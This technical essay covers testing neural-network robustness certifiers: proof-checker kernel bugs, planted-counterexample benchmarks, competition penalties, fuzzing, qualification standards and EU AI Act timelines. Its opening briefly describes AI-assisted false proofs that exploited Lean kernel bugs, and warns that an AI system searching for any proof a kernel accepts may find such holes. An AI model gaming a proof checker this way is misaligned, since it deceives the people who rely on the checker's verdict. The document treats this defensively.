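Lean's developers fixed several such bugs in 2026. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1, published on 22 July, Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already subvert proof checking in simpler ways. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

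The bug fixed six days later in Lean 4.32.2 was more serious because it could also get past comparator. Ramana Kumar had used it in a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. AI had helped produce the disproof, according to Lean's account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a reduced example.

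A second kernel, written independently, catches many of these errors. The notes for Lean 4.33.0 recommend using one, such as nanoda, alongside comparator. But nanoda also had a bug when Kumar found the one in Lean's own kernel, and he showed that a single false proof could exploit both. The notes for Lean 4.33.1 describe another false proof that both kernels accepted, although the developers believe a third kernel, lean4lean, would have rejected it.

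An honest mathematician is unlikely to trigger such a bug. The risk is greater when a supplier wants a certificate accepted, or when an AI system searches for any proof that the kernel will pass. In either case, the buyer should recheck the proof with at least one other kernel, using current versions of both. For a certifier like Murray's, though, an ordinary mistake in the 2,000 lines of Python is much more likely to cause a false certificate than a bug in Rocq.

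## Testing the toolchain before relying on it

Tests can find ordinary mistakes in a certifier, including those in parts that no proof covers, such as the program that reads the network file. They can prove a certifier unsound by exposing a single false certificate, but they cannot prove it sound. An engineer should start with cases whose right answers are known, where failures are easiest to diagnose, and finish by attacking the network that will be deployed.

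### Networks with known answers

The simplest test is to give a verifier a property that the network violates and see whether it reports a proof. But most verifiers begin with a quick attack. If the attack finds a counterexample, the verifier stops before running the code that produces proofs, so that code goes untested. If no attack succeeds, usually nobody knows whether a counterexample exists.

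Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, solve this problem by training networks with counterexamples that attacks rarely find:

1. For half of the inputs in a synthetic dataset, they pick a random point within the l∞ radius and a random wrong class.
2. They train the network to choose the wrong class at that point, but only by a small margin, because a large one would make the point easier to find.
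3. They also train the network to resist attacks everywhere else. Each pass reuses attacks from several recent passes, because training against only the newest ones often undid earlier progress.
4. They discard any case in which the planted point doesn't work or a stronger attack finds a counterexample.

Zhou and colleagues' collection has 26 networks, including vision transformers, and 206 planted counterexamples. Any reported proof for one of those 206 cases is false. Half of the inputs have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every property fails. Zhou and colleagues used the collection to find bugs in alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

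SoundnessBench responds to a problem in the 2023 verification competition. Marabou reported a proof for every property of the small vision transformers, and no other tool could find a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a fault in how Marabou used an outside solver. ACT's 200 proofs out of 200 on the same benchmark in 2026 deserve similar suspicion. On the CIFAR-100 networks, ACT proved only 35 properties, against 127 for alpha-beta-CROWN. SoundnessBench's transformers would be a good test of ACT, but the 2026 competition used a version of SoundnessBench without them, and ACT did not enter that benchmark.

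The competition's 3-SAT benchmark also has known answers. Half of its 100 formulas have a solution and half do not. The table gives the 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues report for the tools with results on both benchmarks.

| Tool | SoundnessBench, 60 tasks: proofs / counterexamples / penalties | 3-SAT, 100 tasks: proofs / counterexamples / penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 14 / 45 / 1 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
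| Vibecheck | 14 / 39 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 / 7 / 0 | 39 / 50 / 0 |
| CORA | 14 / 0 / 0 | 50 / 49 / 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 / 13 / 8 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| n2v | 0 / 14 / 0 | 0 / 50 / 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 / 0 / 0 | 31 / 34 / 14 |

A penalty can mean either a false proof or an invalid counterexample. Alpha-beta-CROWN's penalty was almost certainly for an invalid counterexample, because the organisers penalise a proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample, and no tool produced one for that task. NeuralSAT's eight penalties were all on properties that other tools showed to be violated, so some or all of them may have been for false proofs. Alpha-beta-CROWN's developers proposed this benchmark, so the tool's 45 counterexamples are less impressive than Vibecheck's 39.

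CORA passed SoundnessBench by proving the 14 properties that hold and leaving the rest undecided. A certifier with loose bounds will also pass by leaving properties undecided, even if it has bugs. For example, a global Lipschitz certifier would probably leave nearly every property undecided on the benchmark's networks, because they were not trained to have small Lipschitz bounds.

A good test for a Lipschitz certifier uses networks whose exact distance to the decision boundary is known. An engineer can build one from orthogonal weight matrices, with biases large enough to keep every ReLU unit on throughout the ball being certified. The network is then linear in the ball, so the budget should equal the true distance, less a small allowance for rounding. If the certifier accepts a radius even 0.1% above that distance, it has a bug.

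### Comparing independent tools

When nobody knows the right answer, the engineer can run several tools and investigate any disagreement. A valid counterexample from one tool shows that another tool's proof of the same property is wrong. In the competition, the organisers run each counterexample through the network themselves and ignore the output values the tool reported. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the burden of proof is on the tool that reports a violation.

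The competition's scoring (10 points for a right answer, minus 150 for a wrong one) discourages guessing only if other tools are likely to expose a wrong guess. If q is the chance that a guessed proof is wrong and another tool refutes it, guessing gains points on average when

10 · (1 − q) > 150 · q, or q < 1/16

On the vision transformers, q is close to zero, because other tools are unlikely to find a counterexample.

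In 2026, eight of the 13 tools received a total of 1,135 penalties in the regular track:

| Tool | Penalties | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Most benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classification, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classification |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 3-SAT |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on aircraft collision avoidance |
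| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | 3-SAT |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Such a bug is fairly harmless, because anyone who runs the counterexample will notice that it doesn't work. A false proof is much more dangerous, but the published totals don't distinguish false proofs from faulty counterexamples.

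The final ranking is also a poor guide to soundness. A tool's score on one benchmark cannot fall below zero, so NeuralSAT, with 86 penalties on sentence classification, lost only its score on that benchmark and still came fourth overall.

Comparing tools' results can miss unsound proofs, and SobolBox is the best example. It estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports a proof if no output in the estimated range violates the property. The true range may be wider, and its developer describes these proofs as unsound. The organisers, who compared its results with those of twelve other tools, still credited it with 204 proofs and penalised it only twice, because most of the properties it reported as proved do hold.

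Comparing tools also does not reveal errors that they share. SuperSimple uses a bound-propagation library written by alpha-beta-CROWN's developers, and at least six of the tools can call the optimisation solver Gurobi. An engineer who wants an independent check should choose a tool with different bounding code and a different solver.

### Which counterexamples count

A counterexample close to the edge of the permitted region may be valid in one program and invalid in another. Before 2026, the competition allowed a small tolerance on the property's constraints, which could turn a true property into a false one.

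Suppose the property is that the example network gives the same answer everywhere within an l∞ radius of 0.4999 around (1, 0.5). The property holds because the margin in that box is at least 0.0002. But if inputs may exceed their limits by 0.0001, a tool can submit (1, 0), where the scores tie, as a counterexample. One tool has then proved the property while another has an accepted counterexample, and the organisers could have to treat both as correct.

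Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers run it in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing ONNX files, and sort the result into one of three classes:

| Output in the reference run | Points for the tool | Refutes other tools' proofs? |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the property exactly | 10 | Yes |
| Misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | 10 | No |
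| Misses by more | −150 | No |

The organisers created the middle class to avoid penalising a tool whose outputs differ slightly from ONNX Runtime's. At a radius of 0.49996, for example, the box includes (1, 0.00004), where the margin is 0.00008. A tool that submits this point gets the full score, and so does a tool that proves the property. The two answers still contradict each other, but a correct tool can no longer lose 150 points because of a near-miss.

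The rule leaves open which arithmetic is correct. Suppose the box extends down to x₂ = 2⁻²⁶. In exact arithmetic the first class always has the higher score, so a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can correctly prove the property. But the reference run uses float32, in which the scores at (1, 2⁻²⁶) tie. The tie counts as an exact violation, so the verifier loses 150 points for a proof that is valid under its own assumptions. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that fixing which software is used makes such verdicts reproducible but leaves them dependent on one implementation.

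An engineer testing a product should run each counterexample in the product's runtime. If the answer changes there, the certificate is false for that product, even if it holds in exact arithmetic. The engineer should list near-misses separately, because they may become real violations after a software update.

### Consistency checks and fuzzing

A certifier can return the right verdict even when its bounds are wrong, so an engineer should also check the intermediate results. One way is to run the network on inputs sampled from the region and confirm that every value in every layer lies within the range the certifier computed for it. Ladner and colleagues list such a check among ACT's features.

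Suppose a faulty certifier ignores the minus sign in W1 when it chooses which ends of the input ranges to combine. At (1, 0.5) with an l∞ radius of 0.45, it subtracts the lower end of x₂ from the lower end of x₁, and the upper end from the upper end. Both results are 0.5, so it computes the second unit's input as always 0.5, when the true range is [−0.4, 1.4]. It then treats the unit as always on and certifies the radius. The network is robust at this radius, so comparing the verdict with those of other tools would not reveal the error. But sampling the input (1.2, 0.3) would, because the unit's input there is 0.9, which is outside the computed range.

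Random samples are much less effective at catching bugs when there are many inputs. If a unit adds up 784 pixels, each of which can move by up to r, its value can move by up to 784r. With random changes spread evenly between −r and r, the standard deviation of the sum is only about 16r, so random samples would almost never expose a bug that reduced the computed range to ±100r, nearly eight times too small. The engineer should also test inputs chosen to push each unit to its limits. In the first layer, these can be found by moving every input in the direction given by the sign of its weight. In later layers, gradient ascent can find extreme values.

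The same idea applies to each part of a Lipschitz certifier:

- **Norms.** No vector may stretch by more than the computed spectral norm. Power iteration is useful here because its estimate comes from below. If it exceeds the certifier's supposed upper bound by more than rounding can explain, the bound is wrong.
- **Lipschitz constants.** For any two inputs, the change in the margin divided by the distance between them must not exceed L.
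- **Rounding allowances.** The difference between the float32 and float64 outputs must not exceed the certifier's allowance for both formats. This is the part of Murray's Python program that most needs testing.

Fuzzing means running these checks on many altered cases. ACT's developers alter the inputs, but an engineer should alter the weights too, because ordinary networks rarely trigger bugs involving extreme values. Testing a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵ and an input of 1 would have exposed the underestimated norm in the published code for globally robust training.

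Some changes to a network should leave the certifier's answer unchanged, such as the rescaling that Tobler and colleagues used to produce their false certificates. That rescaling also leaves the product of the norms the same, so if the certified budget rises noticeably, the certifier has a bug. ReluSplitter's pairs of equivalent networks allow a similar test for branch-and-bound tools. If a tool returns a proof for one version and a clear counterexample for the other, there is an error.

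When fuzzing finds a failure, the network involved may be too large to debug by hand. Zhou and colleagues mention DelBugV, a tool that shrinks such a network while keeping the failure.

Consistency checks can't catch every error. A certifier may compute every range correctly and still apply the wrong decision rule, or check a property that the engineer mistyped. These checks also don't catch invalid counterexamples, which may account for some of ACT's ten penalties.

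### Replaying known false certificates

Each false certificate discovered can become a permanent test. The test record needs the weights, the certified input, the altered input, the radius, the number format and the software that ran the network. The engineer should recompute the distance between the two inputs in exact arithmetic, since rounding could make a point just outside the certified radius appear to be inside it. Murray rechecked all his pairs this way, separately from the search that found them.

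His collection includes 90 float32 pairs at tiny radii and 598 pairs of ordinary images for the networks with inflated biases. His new certifier rejected all of them. The 598 rejections are weaker evidence than they seem, because the certifier certified nothing on those networks, and a program that refused every request would have produced the same result.

Each replay test therefore needs a matching test in which the certifier should issue certificates. Murray's certifier still certified 95.50% of the test images for the original digit classifier, so it wasn't rejecting everything. A good collection would also include the cases on which other certifiers failed: the rescaled digit classifier, the inputs with tied scores, and the backdoor hidden behind very large numbers. Replay tests catch known errors that return, but an author who has studied these cases can fix them all and still miss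 a new error.

### Attacks from the other side

A certifier gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest violation, and a successful attack gives an upper bound, because the nearest violation can't be further away than the one the attack found. At (0, 1), the example network's Lipschitz budget is 0.5 and an attack can find a tie about 0.71 away, so the budget is at least 70% of the true distance.

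The same approach works for a whole test set. In Murray's test of a CIFAR-10 classifier, 46.1% of the images were certified and 33.4% were shown not to be robust, so the truly robust share lies between 46.1% and 66.6%. The remaining 20.5% are undecided, and the worst-case allowance for float32 raises that share to 47.7%. The size of the undecided share alone is not enough to tell whether the certifier or the attack is at fault.

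If an attack changes the classifier's answer for a certified image within the certified radius, the certificate is false, unless the attack measured distance in the wrong norm or used different weights. In the worst case, the percentages of certified images and successfully attacked images add up to more than 100%, as they did for the rescaled digit classifier.

Attacks detect small errors only where the budget is close to the true distance to the nearest tie. Suppose a bug lowers the example network's L from 2 to 1.8, which raises the budget at both (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) to 0.556. At (1, 0.5), an attack that moves just over 0.5 changes the answer and exposes the bug. At (0, 1), the nearest tie is 0.71 away, so the certificate is still correct despite the wrong L, and no attack there can reveal the bug.

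An engineer can measure how sensitive an attack is by deliberately breaking a copy of the certifier, for example by halving every L. If the attack finds no contradictions in the broken copy, then finding none in the real certifier is little evidence that the real one is correct.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a certifier issues false certificates at a rate p. The chance that n independent tests all miss the problem is (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming that each test would recognise a false certificate. Setting this chance to 5% gives

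p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n tests find no false certificates, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate of false certificates is below about 3/n. For 300 tests the limit is 1%, and for 10,000 it is 0.03%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests.

However, an attack may miss violations. If it finds only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n, and the share it finds is usually unknown. Planted counterexamples avoid this problem because the right answer is known.

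The tests must also be independent. Running ten thousand images through one network tests the calculation of its Lipschitz constants only once, because every certificate uses the same constants. The sample size for finding bugs in that calculation is therefore the number of networks. A certifier that passed on all 26 SoundnessBench networks could still fail on about 11% of similar networks.

The limit applies only to cases drawn from the same source as the tests. Murray attacked about 22,550 certified test images on three ordinary networks at their usual radii and found no false certificates. By the 3/n rule, his attack could refute at most about 0.013% of such certificates. But after he inflated the biases of the CIFAR-10 network to make the certifier issue false certificates, the same attack refuted 7.9% of them, about 600 times the limit for ordinary networks.

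### A plan for a digit classifier

Suppose an engineer wants to certify the digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 128 units. The product will run it in float32, the l2 radius is 0.3, and the certifier is Murray's Python program. The table gives a possible plan. The engineer can adjust the numbers of cases and the usefulness targets, but a soundness test allows no failures.

| Test | Soundness: fails if | Usefulness: should also |
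|---|---|---|
| 1. Example network | A budget exceeds 0.5 at (1, 0.5) or 0.708 at (0, 1), or the tie at (1, 0) gets a certificate | Give at least 0.49 at (1, 0.5) |
| 2. 300 small networks with known distances | It certifies any radius 0.1% above the true distance | Certify 90% of the true distance |
| 3. 1,000 altered networks, including tiny weights and huge biases | A sampled value exceeds a computed norm, Lipschitz constant or rounding allowance | Finish without crashing |
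| 4. Comparison with the certifier proved in Dafny | It certifies an image that the Dafny program refuses | Lose less than 1 point of certified images to rounding |
| 5. Replay of known false certificates | It certifies any of them | Certify at least 95% of images on the original network |
| 6. Attack on 10,000 new images in the product's runtime | An attack changes the answer for any certified image | Leave less than 5% of images undecided |

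Test 4 works because allowing for rounding can only remove certificates. If an image passes the check that allows for rounding but fails the one that doesn't, at least one program is wrong. The two programs calculate the norms slightly differently, so the engineer should examine a disagreement in the last few decimal places before concluding that either has a bug.

For a second comparison, the engineer can use alpha-beta-CROWN, which shares no code with either Lipschitz certifier. An l2 certificate of 0.3 on a digit image guarantees an l∞ radius of 0.0107. If alpha-beta-CROWN finds a counterexample within that smaller region and the product's runtime reproduces it, the certificate is false.

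Before relying on test 6, the engineer should halve the Lipschitz constants in a copy of the certifier and confirm that the attack finds false certificates. If the original certifier then certifies 9,550 of the new images and the attack refutes none of those certificates, the rate of certificates that this attack could refute is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence.

If any soundness test fails, the engineer should stop using the certifier, find the cause, and add the case to the replay collection. After the repair, the engineer must rerun all six tests, with fresh images for test 6, because a repair made after seeing the old images may have fixed only those cases. The same applies after a change to the runtime or number format.

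If an outside supplier provided the weights, the engineer can't use the 0.03% figure, because the supplier may have chosen weights that pass these tests. The engineer then has to rely on the proof behind the certifier, and someone who did not write the Python program should check that it implements every term in that proof.

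## Using a certified budget in an approval or deployment decision

Once a certifier has passed its tests, someone must decide whether the network can be used. Inside a company this is often a release manager, while for aircraft or machinery it may be a regulator or an outside assessor. They know from the budget how far an input can move before the answer can change, but they also need to know why that distance matters in operation, whether the certifier was fit for this use, and what the product does with inputs that fail the check.

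### Linking the radius to a hazard

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. An engineer has to state which aspect of performance must stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and where it will operate, but "certified at 0.3" gives none of this information.

Suppose a camera takes grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, with random noise whose standard deviation is two grey levels. The noise moves a typical image by 2 × √784 = 56 levels in the l2 norm, or 0.22 when pixel values are rescaled to between 0 and 1. This distance varies little between images because each has so many pixels, so a certified radius of 0.3 comfortably covers the noise. If the standard deviation is three levels, the typical distance is 0.33, and the same radius covers the noise in almost none of the images. An approver therefore cannot judge from the radius alone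 whether it covers the camera's noise.

*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) describes how such evidence could fit into a development cycle. A domain expert writes formal properties, and a verifier checks each one. Because a network may not satisfy them all, the safety standard can require only that a significant fraction hold. Developers repair the network until it meets the standard, then monitor its inputs after deployment and write new properties when the inputs change.

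The fraction of properties that hold is useful for comparing two versions of a network, but relying on it alone for approval is risky. If 950 of 1,000 properties hold, the 50 failures could all concern driving at night. An approver should therefore ask for the fraction in each operating condition and name the properties that must hold without exception.

### Qualifying the certifier

Aviation has long had rules for software tools. DO-178C is the main guidance for aircraft software, and its companion DO-330 covers the tools that engineers use to build and check that software. A tool needs qualification if engineers rely on its output in place of a required activity and do not check that output separately. The five qualification levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A tool's level depends on what a fault in it could do and on the software level, which runs from A, where a failure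 could be catastrophic, to D, where the effect is minor.

| Software level | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and its result replaces other checks | Tool could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A certifier that examines a finished network cannot introduce a fault but can miss one, so it would normally need only TQL-5. For TQL-5, the user writes down what the tool must do and shows by testing that it does so in the user's own environment, without needing the source code. If a company uses the certificates to justify dropping other tests on level A or B software, the certifier needs TQL-4, and its developer must also supply detailed requirements for the tool and evidence that it meets them.

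TQL-5 is lenient for a program whose mistake could conceal a dangerous fault. This leniency is reasonable for ordinary software because reviews and other tests give engineers further chances to find the fault. But nobody can review a network's weights line by line, and ordinary tests rarely find adversarial examples, so an approver would be right to ask for more than the minimum, such as a proof that the certifier's method is correct and the results of attacks on certified inputs.

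Under DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, applicants should show that their method is sound and that its assumptions hold. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic would not meet the second condition unless the applicant dealt with rounding separately.

Qualification also applies only to a stated use. For example, Murray's theory of rounding requires activation functions that a computer can evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU, the absolute value and hard tanh, which excludes sigmoid and ordinary tanh. An engineer who replaced ReLU with tanh could not rely on the earlier qualification.

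For cars, ISO 26262 assigns a tool confidence level based on whether a fault in the tool could introduce or miss an error, and how likely somebody is to notice. A certifier can miss an error, so if nobody rechecks its results, it falls into TCL3, the most demanding of three levels. For components in the two highest safety classes, the standard then most strongly recommends validating the tool or developing it under a safety standard, and gives a weaker recommendation to relying on a long record of trouble-free use.

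Written proofs can reduce this work. If a separate checker examines every proof, it is likely to reveal an error in the verifier, so the verifier can be classified as TCL1 and need no qualification. The checker and any software it depends on then need qualification instead. This favours checkers that do their own exact arithmetic over the 800-line checker described earlier, which relies on the commercial solver Gurobi.

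Qualifying the certifier does not make the network acceptable. In *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a thesis written jointly with Airbus, Vidot (2022) explained that DO-178C depends on engineers writing down the requirements and showing that the product meets them, but in machine learning the training data express part of the requirements. Vidot concluded that machine learning systems could not meet some certification objectives, so manufacturers could not yet install them on aircraft.

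### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The EU's AI Act regulates robustness most directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require them to declare a robustness radius. They may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve robustness, and must take measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". Article 15 does not mention certified bounds, but a provider could offer one as evidence.

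These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to two later dates:

- **2 December 2027**, instead of August 2026, for the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics and employment.
- **2 August 2028**, instead of August 2027, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, listed in Annex I.

The regulation gives the late arrival of standards as one reason for the delay. It also exempts a type and model already on the market before the relevant date, unless its design later changes significantly. A provider who retrains a network after that date may have to show that the change is not significant, and a certificate covering the permitted updates could help.

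Cars, civil aviation and rail fall under a separate part of Annex I (Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*), where the Act works mainly through each sector's own legislation. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission must also take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15, into account when it makes the detailed rules for aviation.

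What counts as "appropriate" will depend largely on harmonised standards. If the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European Commission requested standards on ten subjects, including robustness, according to its *General FAQ*. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies responsible, adopted emergency measures in October 2025 to have key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

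The robustness standard, EN 18229-5, will almost certainly miss that target. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page of DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the project's start date. A draft on cybersecurity is further along, and CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) lists its public consultation as running from May to July 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first standard to receive a citation was EN 18286, which covers quality management.

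The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 gives a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks, according to the scope in CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*. The standard is voluntary, and following it creates no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. ISO/IEC have also drafted a third part on statistical methods, which could suit networks too large for proofs.

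Machine learning guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, treats formal methods as one possible way to show that a model is stable. EASA published the second issue of this guidance in March 2024 and opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, on developing and approving aircraft products that contain machine learning. It was still a draft in late 2025, and such a standard becomes a route to approval only when an authority recognises it.

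| Rule or standard | Status | Role of a certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Neither required nor mentioned; possible evidence |
| EN 18229-5, robustness | Project began in August 2026 | Undecided |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published, voluntary | Accepted, with a method for producing it |
| EASA guidance | Second issue in 2024; consultation on specifications opened in 2025 | Accepted as one kind of evidence, not required |
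| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft in late 2025 | No requirement in force from the draft |

None of these rules obliges a developer to certify a network, so approvers have considerable discretion and little guidance on how to use it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15. *Lost in Vagueness* points out that the Commission requested technical options suited to each system's purpose, but the planned standards lacked that detail.

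### Three cases from aviation

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden units, to replace its lookup table of more than two gigabytes. The networks are a research prototype and a standard test for verifiers. In the 2026 competition, the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 186 tasks, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

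An approver cannot use these totals as they stand. The tasks apply four rules to all 45 networks and six more to one network each. Katz and colleagues, who wrote the rules in 2017, excluded three networks from two of them, but the competition applies those two rules to every network. Some counterexamples may therefore show only that a rule is too broad. Someone who understands the aircraft has to examine each counterexample and decide whether to repair the network, narrow the rule or restrict the operation.

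The 139 proofs are easier to use, and an approver can check written proofs instead of trusting the verifier. Picid's written proofs for this benchmark took an average of 173 seconds to check, so checking 139 similar proofs would take about seven hours on one processor core. But each rule concerns a single piece of advice, so proving that two aircraft never collide would also require a model of how they move and how pilots or autopilots respond.

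In ForMuLA, a study published in 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace examined a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing. They checked whether small input disturbances could change the estimate too much, and whether signs of greater wear could wrongly lengthen it. The second property comes directly from engineering knowledge and does not require an arbitrary limit on the size of input disturbances.

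Vidot studied a similar property in a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. The method computes lower and upper bounds on the share of the input space where the network breaks the expected ordering, which is more useful to an approver than a result of "not proved". If the violations occupy between 1% and 3% of the space, for example, the approver can ask whether the product can avoid using the network in those conditions. The approver can also ask how often aircraft operate there, since even a small region may matter a great deal if aircraft enter it on every wet runway.

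### Checking outputs at run time

A product can also run the certifier on each input as it arrives and use the network's answer only if the check passes. Otherwise, it falls back on something simpler, such as slowing down, using another sensor or asking a person. The uncertified share of the test set estimates the fallback rate, provided that the test inputs resemble those the product receives.

Murray's worst-case check for float32 certifies 18.90% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so a product built on that classifier would fall back 81.1% of the time. At one decision per second, that is about 2,900 fallbacks an hour. If each took a person ten seconds, handling them would require about eight people working continuously.

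Measuring the rounding error against float64 reduces the fallback rate to about 67%, but at run time this requires a float64 run for every input, so it makes more sense to use the float64 answer. The false certificates that Murray found in float64 had radii of at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, and his rounding-aware check lost no certificates in that format. The table shows what his figures imply for a run-time check.

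| Test set | Fallback rate, float32 | Fallback rate, float64 | Accepted answers that are wrong, float64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 4.5% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Fashion MNIST | 17.8% | 16.4% | 4.9% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 15.0% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.1% | 53.9% | 22.1% |

The last column comes from comparing the certified share with certified robust accuracy. Even after rejecting more than half of the CIFAR-10 images, the product would accept a wrong answer more than one time in five, because the check filters out only unstable answers and many wrong answers are stable. A product that needs correct answers therefore needs a second source of evidence for the inputs that pass, as well as a fallback for those that fail.

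Failures also tend to occur together. If a camera saw a sign in five frames and each frame had an independent 4.5% chance of failing, all five would fail for about one sign in five million. In practice, dirt on the sign affects every frame, so the real rate could be close to 4.5%. An attacker may also be able to cause fallbacks deliberately by moving inputs towards a decision boundary. The fallback must therefore remain safe even when the product uses it for long periods.

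Speed is less of a problem for small dense networks. Murray's certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, and a camera at 30 frames per second delivers a frame every 33. However, a certifier that runs inside the product is no longer a development tool, so DO-330 and the tool rules of ISO 26262 don't apply to it. Its developers have to meet the same standard as for any other safety software in the product, which means a Python research program would need rewriting.

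### An acceptance record for a sign reader

Suppose a warehouse vehicle reads a single printed digit at the entrance to each aisle that sets its speed limit. If it misreads the digit, it could drive too fast near people. Under the amended AI Act, a component whose failure endangers people counts as a safety component, and because the vehicle is machinery, the new AI requirements would apply through the machinery rules.

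The example below uses the figures for Murray's digit classifier as if they came from 10,000 images taken in this warehouse. It assumes the camera with noise of two grey levels.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | The digit stays the same within an l2 radius of 0.3 |
| Reason for the radius | Camera noise moves an image by about 0.22 |
| Hazards outside the radius | Dirt, glare, motion blur, damaged or forged signs; separate tests required |
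| Certified share | 95.50% in float32, with the worst-case rounding allowance |
| Uncertified readings | Drive at walking pace until a later frame passes or the vehicle leaves the aisle |
| Certified but wrong | Up to 34 in 10,000 readings |
| Protection against wrong readings | A separate limiter caps the speed at a level safe for every aisle; the network can only lower it |
| Certifier | Development version passed the full test plan; product version written and tested as safety software |
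| Files and settings | Hashes, number format and software versions, as in the earlier artefact record |
| Reassessment | New camera, weights or runtime, or more than 600 fallbacks per 10,000 readings |
| Decision | Approved for this warehouse with the limiter active; named person responsible |

The approval decision depends on the entry for wrong readings. A fleet that reads 10,000 signs a day could accept up to 34 wrong digits a day even if no disturbance is larger than the radius. If the network could raise the speed limit, those errors would justify refusing approval however good the certificates were. With the limiter, a wrong digit can still make the vehicle drive faster than the sign allows, but not faster than the speed that the safety assessment has already accepted for every aisle.

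The fallback count is also an easy way to notice that conditions have changed. There should be about 450 fallbacks a day across the fleet. If the readings were independent, the daily count would usually stay within about 40 of that, but dirty signs make it vary more, so the limit in the record is 600. When the count passes that limit, engineers can inspect the images that failed, much as Singh and colleagues suggest for changed inputs. The count will not reveal every change, because a damaged sign can produce a wrong answer with a large margin.

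### Should regulators require certificates?

Requiring a certified budget would give suppliers a reason to do work that buyers cannot easily judge. Test accuracy does not reveal inflated biases in a network like Murray's digit classifier. A supplier can also manipulate tests against known attacks by choosing a weak one. Singh and colleagues add that a proof also covers inputs missing from the test set.

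Opponents can reply that a requirement would steer money towards failures that mathematicians can describe, while dirt, unusual objects and broken sensors may cause far more accidents than tiny changes to pixels. A badly written rule would also be easy to satisfy. For example, if it let suppliers choose the radius, they could choose a very small one.

Lower accuracy can make a certified network more dangerous overall. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 is wrong on about 24% of unaltered images, while the larger LipNeXt is wrong on 43%. Suppose an attacker alters some of the images by up to 36/255 and always fools the ordinary network. LipNeXt is certified and correct on 41.2% of images, so it is wrong on at most 58.8% of the altered ones. Under these assumptions, LipNeXt makes fewer errors overall only if the attacker alters at least a quarter to a third of all images. Few products face attacks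 on that scale, although an attacker who chooses when an error happens may do more harm than random mistakes.

This calculation is a reason not to impose a general requirement on image classifiers, but it does not apply to small controllers. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs with physical meanings, the rules directly concern dangerous advice, and current tools can settle every task without retraining the network for certification. A developer who releases such a controller without attempting a proof omits readily available evidence about a serious hazard.

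Regulators could require proofs, or a written reason for their absence, for components with a few measurable inputs and a clear safety rule. For larger perception systems, they would do better to first require a justified list of likely failures, with tests for each, and to accept certificates as evidence for the disturbances they cover. The developer should report three figures together: the radius, the uncertified share and the accuracy lost in obtaining the certificate. Otherwise, the developer can improve one by making another worse and leave out the worse figure.
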